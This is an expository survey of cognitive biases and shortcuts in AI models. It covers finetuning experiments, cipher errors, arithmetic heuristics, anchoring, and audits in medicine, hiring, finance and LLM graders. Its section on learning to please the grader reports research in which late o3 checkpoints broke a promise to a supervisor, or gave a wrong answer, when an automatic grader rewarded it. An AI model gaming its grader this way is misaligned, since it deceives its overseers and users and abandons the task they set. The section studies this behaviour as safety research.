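Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with finetuned versions of them on three biases. One was the certainty effect. Offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to take the chance at $4,000. Offered an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000, they tend to take the $3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities multiplied by four. If u is how much a person values a sum, then

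0.20 × u($4,000) > 0.25 × u($3,000) implies 0.80 × u($4,000) > u($3,000)

so by the standard theory of rational choice nobody should switch, however cautious they are.

The second was the decoy effect, in which people become more likely to choose one of two products when an option plainly worse than that product is added. The third was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument more readily when its conclusion is believable, which Dasgupta and Lampinen had already found in language models. The table shows two of the three model families, and positive scores again indicate a bias in the human direction.

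| Bias | GPT-3, pretrained | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | Mistral 7B, pretrained | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Decoy favouring the dearer product | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper product | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

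Finetuning strengthened the certainty effect and belief bias in both families. Google's T5 showed the same pattern, although its increase in the certainty effect was too small to be reliable. The decoy results were less clear. The finetuned T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so a decoy could hardly have made it choose that product more often.

Preference finetuning may have added to the effect. An intermediate version of GPT-3.5 with only instruction tuning scored 0.24 on the certainty effect, while the version also trained on human preferences scored 0.67. But OpenAI never published exactly how the two versions differed.

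A model can score near zero on a bias test because it ignores what the options are. In the decoy test, the pretrained GPT-3 almost always picked the last option, so its score isn't evidence that it has no bias. On the belief bias test, both bias and accuracy rose from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was more accurate and less biased than GPT-3.5 on that test, but it had the strongest decoy effect.

A side experiment in *Instructed to Bias* suggests that finetuning can reveal a bias as well as create one. Itzhak and colleagues gave the pretrained Mistral sample questions, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt, to show it the format. Its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the finetuned version's score without examples. The samples didn't mention gambles, so the model had probably picked up the bias in pretraining and only needed to be shown how to answer the questions.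 The other pretrained models stayed close to zero, though, so this can't fully explain the bias in finetuned models.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found something similar inside models from several families. It tested biases triggered by a cue in the prompt, such as agreeing with an answer the user has suggested. Pretrained models almost never followed the cues, but they contained a faint version of the internal pattern associated with following them. Finetuning made it three to five times as strong.

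Finetuning can also weaken biases. Kraishan compares the results of *Instructed to Bias* with Hagendorff's finding that ChatGPT mostly avoided the tempting wrong answers that earlier GPT models gave.

### Swapping the finetuning data

Comparing a model before and after finetuning doesn't show whether a bias came from the finetuning examples or from something in the pretrained model that any finetuning would have brought out. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate these two sources by swapping the finetuning examples between two models.

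They chose OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and T5-11B because the training data for both are public and because finetuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions.

| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, finetuned | T5, pretrained | T5, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
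| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

OLMo's developers had finetuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants. T5's developers had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Itzhak and colleagues finetuned each model on each dataset. If the finetuning data caused the biases, swapping the datasets should have swapped the directions of the two models' biases.

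They ran each of the four combinations three times, which produced 12 models. Each run used a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples. To save money, they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They scored every model on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg's battery.

The repeats mattered because scores could vary widely between runs. On status quo bias, the three runs of OLMo on Tulu scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27, so anyone who had trained only one model could have reported a bias in either direction. Averages over three runs were steadier and correlated moderately with the scores of the original finetuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). Here are the averages for five of the biases.

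| Bias | OLMo on Tulu | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | +0.07 | +0.12 |
| Anchoring | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| Framing | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Loss aversion | +0.19 | −0.09 | +0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias varied most clearly with the pretrained model. All six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above it, regardless of the data they were finetuned on. Anchoring and framing also varied with the pretrained model, but loss aversion varied with the finetuning data.

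The certainty effect is less convincing than the published conclusion suggests, because OLMo retrained on its own data averaged zero and did not reproduce the −0.13 that had helped make the effect a good test case. The framing result also needs careful interpretation, because the original T5, fully finetuned on Flan, scored 0.44, higher than the original OLMo's 0.35.

To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as coordinates and measured the distances between models. They summarised these with the silhouette score. For one model it is

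(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other models in its own group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
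| By finetuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

In this comparison, pretraining clearly influenced the models' biases more than finetuning data did. When an algorithm sorted the models into two groups using their scores for individual scenarios and no information about their training, it also split them by pretrained model, with two exceptions. But models that shared a pretrained model were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and models that shared finetuning data were only about 4% closer.

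As a check, Itzhak and colleagues took six models that other groups had fully finetuned from Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B, on either Tulu-2 or a set of shared ChatGPT conversations. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a silhouette score of 0.096, while grouping them by finetuning data gave 0.014. The agreement is encouraging because this check didn't depend on LoRA, but six models is a small sample. There are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect split by pretraining would occur by chance one time in ten.

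The bigger problem is that OLMo and T5 differ in more than their pretraining text. They also differ in size and architecture, and T5 learned to fill gaps in passages while OLMo learned to predict the next word. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters. It is evidence against the finetuning data as the main source of the biases, but it does little to settle whether models copy them from human text or produce them through their own computation. Separating those explanations would require pretraining models of one design on different texts, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

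They also tested only instruction tuning, so preference finetuning could still have a larger effect. Two other papers suggest that preference finetuning doesn't simply erase what a model learned earlier. It often relies on a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama initially favored words about agency (roughly, getting things done), while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about communion (getting on with others). More preference data narrowed the difference but didn't reliably remove it.

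*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed a small model, OLMo 2 1B, through the later stages of finetuning. Its score on a stereotype test stayed between 0.59 and 0.60, where 0.5 would mean no preference for the stereotyped sentence. The measurements begin after instruction tuning and concern social stereotypes, which may behave differently from anchoring or framing.

### Errors from guessing the next word

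Training on text can produce errors that are not in the text. Pretraining teaches a model to guess the next word, and in *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out what mistakes this should cause on other tasks. They predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

One such task is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Decoding it requires only counting back 13 places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

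The reasoning behind the prediction uses Bayes' rule. The best answer to a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | answer) × P(answer)

Here the first term is how well the answer fits the coded message, and the second is how probable the answer is as text. Only one answer fits a cipher, so the first term alone should determine the model's choice. But a model's estimate of the fit is never perfect, so the second term also affects the choice. Suppose the right decoding fits nine times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 20 times as probable as text. The model will then favour the wrong answer by 20 to 9. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

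How common a task is also affects how well a model does it. Shifting each letter 13 places is a popular way to hide spoilers online, but a shift of 12 is very rare. When GPT-4 had to undo a shift of 12, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

These errors have no clear human counterpart. Someone who can decode a message by counting letters has little extra trouble when the message is a strange sentence. If anything, the errors are the reverse of base-rate neglect, since GPT-4 was swayed by a prior probability that it should have ignored, while people in the engineers and lawyers experiment failed to use a relevant one. GPT-4 probably didn't copy these errors from people either, because the internet can't contain many human decodings with mistakes like the apocalypse ending.

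Training a model to reason reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It handled rare versions of tasks far better than earlier models had, and often did as well on them as on common versions until the researchers made the problems harder.

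The o1 model also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. This may help explain Lai's finding that reasoning models take longer on pairings that go against a stereotype. Such pairings are presumably less common in text, so the longer reasoning could be another effect of probability and have little to do with prejudice as people experience it.

### Arithmetic by partial rules

Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence about its computation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, including Llama 3 8B, answer short sums such as 226 − 68 without writing out any working. They found that the models had neither memorised the answers nor learned a general method like the column subtraction that children learn.

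The researchers first located the parts of the network that affect the answer by replacing the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different sum and checking whether the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (single units whose values rise or fall with the input) in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in that layer, were enough to produce the correct answers. They then recorded which sums made each neuron active.

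An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a simple rule. One neuron became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. No single rule identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but many rules each add a little to its score, and together they usually put it ahead of the alternatives.

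Each rule ignores most of the information in the sum, as heuristics do. Together, the rules work more like tallying than take-the-best, because no single rule determines the answer.

To check that the rules produce the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that implemented a particular rule. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums where the rule applied, and fell less on other sums. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum reduced accuracy far more.

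The same mechanism accounts for the model's mistakes. Sums the model got wrong had slightly more relevant rules than sums it got right, not fewer as the researchers had expected, but the rules' combined push towards the right answer was a little weaker. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved copies from different points in training showed the rules building up gradually, with no sign that the model had first used some other method.

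The study by Nikankin and colleagues is the best evidence here that a language model's own computation can produce errors, and that it does so through something like heuristics. It doesn't show that the errors match people's. The researchers defined the categories of rule themselves and concede that they may have imposed human ideas on the network. The models they studied also process a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes it hard to work column by column as a person would. A model that processes one digit at a time might learn a different method.

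### Tracing an anchor through the prompt

No one has analyzed anchoring in that much detail. A more limited analysis in *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured how much the anchor contributes to the probability of each answer in six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B.

Valencia-Clavijo used the original question about African countries in the United Nations as a check, then wrote variations on it in case the models had memorised the original. Each prompt began with a roulette wheel landing on either a high or a low number. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that the model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, rather than collecting one answer, and worked out an average estimate from these probabilities. In most cases the average was higher after the high number than after the low one, although the size of the shift varied a lot between models.

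Phi-2, which Microsoft released without instruction tuning or preference finetuning, was one of the models that ranked highest for anchoring. So anchoring doesn't seem to require either, although Phi-2's training text included material written by finetuned models.

For the attribution, Valencia-Clavijo divided the prompt into four parts: the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the number itself. The contribution of the number to an answer is its Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory:

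β = ⅛ × Σ [log P(answer | S plus the number) − log P(answer | S)]

The sum runs over the eight combinations S of the other three parts, so β is the average change in the answer's log-probability when the number is added to the prompt.

The two kinds of evidence did not always agree. Some models shifted their estimates towards the anchor even though the high number contributed no more than the low one. This can happen because the estimate depends on which answers gain probability relative to the others, and an average over answers can miss that. For example, if a number raised the log-probability of every answer by the same amount, its average contribution would rise but the estimate wouldn't change.

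Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about the models' internal mechanism, and the method couldn't support one, because the anchor would contribute to the answer whether the model adjusted too little from it or copied anchored guesses.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning with an automatic grader can teach a model shortcuts that come from neither human text nor human ratings. The model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a programming task, the grader might run the code and check that it passes some tests. The developers hope the model will learn to write good code, but it could instead learn ways to pass the tests without doing so.

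*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The paper compares it with the network that classified X-rays by hospital, because in both cases the system can produce the right output for the wrong reason. A model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, so a useful test needs a situation where they would behave differently.

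The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by finetuning two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents the preferences were reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

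and users, or another authority such as the company's leadership, always have the opposite preference to the grader's. This matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that users shared it, and adopt the style for their sake.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average over 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents set users against the company's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little.

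They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

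So the late version was more honest than the early one under one set of documents and much less honest under the other. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives a less staged example. A late version of o3 had to give a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

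The evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations for the results and found none that accounted for them. One was that later versions might be better at absorbing or recalling the documents, which would widen the gap without any change in what drives their behaviour. The researchers also measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap on one feature of coding style was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

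Reward-seeking fits the definition of a shortcut, and the obvious human comparison is students who learn what the examiner likes. It is an unusual shortcut because working out what a grader wants can be harder than doing what the user asked, whereas detecting grass is easier than detecting a cow. It is also unclear whether reward-seeking counts as a cognitive bias, since the model that answered 4 hadn't misjudged which numbers are odd.

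The usual remedy for a shortcut is more varied training data, such as photographs of cows on beaches. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would work here, because every new training task also has a grader, and a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on all of them.

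## Audits of models on real tasks

The tests described so far mostly used problems that researchers had designed to expose an error. Auditors look for errors in work people actually give to models, such as reading X-rays or screening job applicants. An audit can show that an error occurs in this work and what harm it does. It rarely shows the cause, because most auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs. It also rarely shows whether a person would have done better, because few auditors give people the same cases.

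### X-rays that revealed the hospital

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported that their neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. To find out how, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt typical networks and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

In the usual training data, the 408 COVID X-rays came from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the other 112,120 came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

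DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with COVID above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. They report an AUC of over 0.99 on new images from the sources used in training. On images from elsewhere, it fell to between 0.70 and 0.76, so the networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. The AUC also fell when all the training images came from one region of Spain, which the researchers had expected to be safer.

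They then edited the images to see what the networks were using. X-rays carry small markers that show left and right, and the style of these markers varied between the sources. In one example, pasting the marker from a COVID image onto an image without COVID raised the network's estimated probability of disease from about one in a million to about a half. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Edits like these give much better evidence of what causes a network's predictions than most audits provide.

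*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) shows how much a network could gain by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on test images from both systems combined, but only 0.805 on images from one system and 0.733 on images from the other. Ranking patients by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

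DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, so testing at a new hospital could miss a demographic shortcut. Better data may help more than a different network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a popular COVID dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

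The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where DeGrave's team worked, announced the result by saying that AI models, like humans, tend to look for shortcuts. But the team compared networks with one another, not with radiologists, so the likeness to humans is only an analogy.

### Misleading remarks in medical cases

Language models can diagnose patients from written descriptions, which may include someone's mistaken opinion. In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) introduced BiasMedQA, an early test of whether such opinions mislead models. They took 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and added a sentence favouring a wrong answer. In one version, a recent patient with similar symptoms had the wrong answer as their diagnosis. In another, most colleagues supposedly agreed with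 the wrong answer.

GPT-4 got 72.7% of the original questions right, and its accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on average when the researchers added a remark. Llama 2 70B Chat's accuracy fell by about 20 points. The remark about colleagues lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 14 points, but telling it that it had previously been confident in the wrong answer hardly lowered it at all.

Some later models did better. In *HALF* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92.5% without the remarks and lost an average of 1.9 points with them. But DeepSeek V3 lost 25 points when a remark presented the wrong answer as doctors' most common choice, and GPT-4.1 lost nearly 10 when a remark presented it as the option the hospital had used for ten years.

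A chatbot's results can change over time even if its name stays the same. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave chatbots the same question about a mammogram in March and August 2023. ChatGPT-3.5 used Bayes' rule correctly in March and got the answer wrong in August, while Google's Bard did the reverse. With so few answers, these changes could easily be due to chance.

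Misleading text can sway a model even when the question includes an image. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports a test of ten models, five of them reasoning models, on 400 radiology questions. Adding a confident, expert-sounding but misleading remark cut average accuracy from 84.8% to 63.7% on text questions and from 59.5% to 14.6% on questions with images. Random guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so the models must have been following the remarks rather than just getting confused by them.

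A patient's mistaken belief can also mislead a model. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026), GPT-4o mini played patients who believed a wrong explanation and emphasised the symptoms that fitted it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, and GPT-3.5's from 64% to 25%. For every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the patients' influence than this share, which means little alone because a third of random errors would match the belief when there are three wrong options.

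None of these tests shows whether the models were wrong to follow the advice. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied who gave the advice. Seven models each diagnosed 1,035 cases without a list of options, then received the same wrong diagnosis from either experienced clinicians or neighbours without medical training. The table shows accuracy for five of the models on 600 exam cases.

| Model | No advice | Wrong advice from neighbours | Wrong advice from clinicians |
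|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 71% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 58% | 53% | 48% |
| Qwen3 4B | 43% | 42% | 36% |
| MedGemma 27B | 64% | 60% | 26% |
| Med42 70B | 56% | 55% | 18% |

The first column comes from a separate run in which the prompt didn't mention that the model could decline to answer, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little. The difference between the two kinds of adviser is much clearer, especially for MedGemma and Med42, two models adapted for medicine.

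Giving more weight to clinicians is sensible in itself. Without advice, the models averaged 57% accuracy across all the cases. If clinicians were right 80% of the time, the models would usually do better to defer to them. This comparison used only wrong advice, so it measured the errors that deferring caused but not those it could prevent. In another part of the study, the models received conflicting opinions from five clinicians, and the models' accuracy rose as more clinicians supported the correct diagnosis.

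*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports how often errors appeared in the written reasoning of 17 models when nobody had planted a misleading remark. The researchers found errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations, with rates from 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. Anchoring was the most common cognitive bias, but process errors, such as ending a search too soon, were more common than biases overall. These rates are approximate because a model's written reasoning can be misleading.

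Only a few medical studies compare models with humans. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes one in which GPT-4 played 500 clinicians. It recommended a lung cancer operation 75% of the time when the description gave survival rates, but 12% when it gave death rates. This gap of 63 percentage points is larger than the 34-point gap among physicians in earlier studies. But a model can be more biased than doctors and still diagnose better. NEJM Journal Watch (2024) describes a trial with 50 physicians in which access to GPT-4 didn't improve their diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone outperformed them.

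### Graders that see an earlier score

Companies often use one language model to grade text from another, for example to decide whether a draft needs more work. The grader may see an earlier grader's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing that score changes the grader's judgement.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, used GPT-5.2 to produce one decent answer to each, and asked eight models to score the answers from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or more meant acceptance. In the control, the grader saw only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. In the treatment, it also saw that the answer was a revision, which attempt it was, and an earlier score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the answer. A third version added only that the answer was a revision.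 Each model graded each answer 100 times per version at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 calls.

| Grader | Change in score | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
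| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was reliable for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Cohen's d divides the change by the typical spread of the scores, which is why Claude has the largest change in points but not the largest d.

The pattern seems to only partly resemble human anchoring. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 in the control, 4.80 when told only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when also shown an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. If the model had started from the earlier score and adjusted too little, the lower number should have pulled its answer down further. It may instead have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the text. On a summarisation task, however, GPT-4.1's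 score rose by about 0.27 for each point in the earlier score, so one explanation may not cover both tasks.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. People had labelled the messages, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of those errors when it wasn't shown the classifier's label, but only 25 when it was. On the other 219 messages, showing the model a wrong label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%.

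These figures show that a wrong label does harm, but they may exaggerate the harm of showing labels in general. The older classifier was right about half the time when choosing among three categories, so its labels carried some information, but GPT-4.1 received only wrong ones.

### The same finances described twice

Financial analysts can present the same figures as good or bad news. Researchers for CFA Institute, a professional body of investment analysts, tested nine OpenAI models on ten scenarios, with 900 prompts for each model (*Managing LLM Bias in Investing*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), one prompt said that a firm had kept 77% of its clients and another said that it had lost 23%.

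Wording affected the models' assessments most strongly and consistently for client retention and drawdown (how far an investment has fallen from its peak). The retention example is a fair test because the percentages of clients kept and lost must add up to 100%, so "77%" can't be read as "at least 77%". Explaining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce the effect. Rewriting the prompt to include both the positive and the negative view worked best, which is unsurprising because neither view is then left out.

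The study covered hypothetical decisions and didn't test investors on the same questions. Auburn University's *Testing how AI makes investment related decisions* (2026) describes a broader test of 48 models on 25 investment questions. That test also found framing effects, anchoring and loss aversion. Sirmans, one of the researchers, concluded that AI "thinks like a human" because it learned from human data, but matching answers alone can't establish that.

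Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, measured models' choices separately from their stated beliefs. The models chose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images made them 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the risky asset but barely changed their estimates of the probability that it was good. An audit that measured only those estimates would have found almost no bias.

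### Names and order in hiring

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. He gave each model every pair twice, swapping the names the second time. All 22 favoured the women's names across 70 professions, and most also tended to pick the candidate listed first. The order effect is the clearer error, because the order gave no information about the candidates.

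Rozado didn't give the CVs to recruiters, but a large field experiment offers a rough human comparison. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, but reply rates for men and women didn't reliably differ on average. The models' preference for women's names therefore doesn't look like a copy of these employers' behavior.

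An employer can reply to both applicants or neither, but Rozado's models had to choose one. A forced choice between equally good CVs can turn a tiny preference into a large gap. When the models rated each CV separately, the difference between men's and women's ratings was negligible.

### Blocking one proxy brings in another

Removing names may not prevent bias if other details reveal the same information, as attending a women's college revealed an applicant's gender to Amazon's hiring tool. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in *Algorithmic Bias* (2020) that human stereotypes work in much the same way.

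A program can treat groups differently without containing any rule about them. For example, it might judge each new applicant by the most similar people in its records, and so repeat whatever pattern those records contain. A person can also go straight from "elderly" to "bad with computers" without holding any general belief about old people. Both can rely on features that seem harmless but correlate with group membership, which Johnson calls proxies. These proxies remain even after deleting group membership from the data or sincerely rejecting the stereotype.

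Suppose two groups are equally large, and a person's postcode and hobby each indicate their group correctly 90% of the time, independently of each other. Both are right in 81% of cases. They disagree in another 18%, where the best guess is right half the time. Using both therefore gives 90% accuracy, the same as using either one alone, so deleting the postcode doesn't make the group any harder to guess.

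Irrelevant social details can greatly affect models' medical judgments. Bhansali (2025) gave six language models descriptions of epilepsy patients that differed in details about wealth and status. Results for the richer and poorer versions differed by 45 percentage points for diagnosis and 25 for treatment.

The most serious objection to Johnson's parallel is that it doesn't extend to remedies. Developers can record each person's group during training and penalise the program whenever its outputs depend on group membership. The penalty acts on all the proxies at once, including ones nobody has identified, and a person trying to give up a stereotype has no equivalent. So Johnson's argument is strong against remedies that only hide information, but it doesn't show that every remedy brings in another proxy. Developers still need data on group membership, and a penalty may also suppress features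 that are relevant to the job.

### When people take over a model's bias

A model's errors can also change its users' judgments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed people 12 faces for half a second and asked whether they were, on average, more happy or more sad. People answered "sad" about 53% of the time, though the correct figure was 50%. A network trained on their answers output "sad" about 65% of the time.

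Training could enlarge a small bias. If a network could learn nothing useful from the faces, it would match the most training answers by labeling every face "sad", which would turn a 53% tendency into 100%. The actual network did learn something from the faces, so the increase was smaller.

New participants gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, participants changed theirs about a third of the time. Their first answers also drifted towards "sad" over the session, so they had picked up the network's bias and were not just deferring to it. Working with another person had a weaker effect, and working with an accurate program improved people's judgement.

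Kyra Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect in hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). The 528 participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they worked alone or with an unbiased AI. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. Because the study included human judgements made with and without the AI's advice, the researchers could show that the advice caused the difference.

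Doctors in a real clinic may be harder to sway. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. A classifier could hardly tell their notes from the other doctors' notes, and the two groups' diagnoses and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. But the researchers hadn't made the chatbot biased, so the trial doesn't show how doctors would respond to consistently wrong assessments.

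## Experiments in removing shortcuts from classifiers

Once an audit has exposed a shortcut, engineers can try to train it out of the network. A standard test for their methods is Waterbirds, the set of bird images that Hermann and colleagues also used. These experiments show whether a method removes the shortcut, which is a separate question from whether it also removes anything useful.

### How an average hides the failure

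In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto lakes, oceans and forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so the four groups formed by bird type and background differ greatly in size.

| | Water background | Land background |
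|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, or 95%. But it would get every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, would be zero.

Real networks aren't quite that bad. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 97.0% accuracy on new images but only 63.7% in its worst group. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training mix, so a network could miss all of them and lose only about 1.2 points of average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set to measure the rare groups properly, then weighted the average to match the training mix.

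### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the images. Group-robust training instead minimises

max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

It works like this:

1. Someone labels every training image with its group.
2. The program gives the four groups equal weight.
3. It shows the network an image and measures the loss. The larger the loss, the more that image's group gains weight at the expense of the others.
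4. It adjusts the network's parameters, with a bigger adjustment for a group with more weight, and moves on to the next image.

If the network finds landbirds in forests easy, their weight dwindles and training concentrates on the waterbirds in forests.

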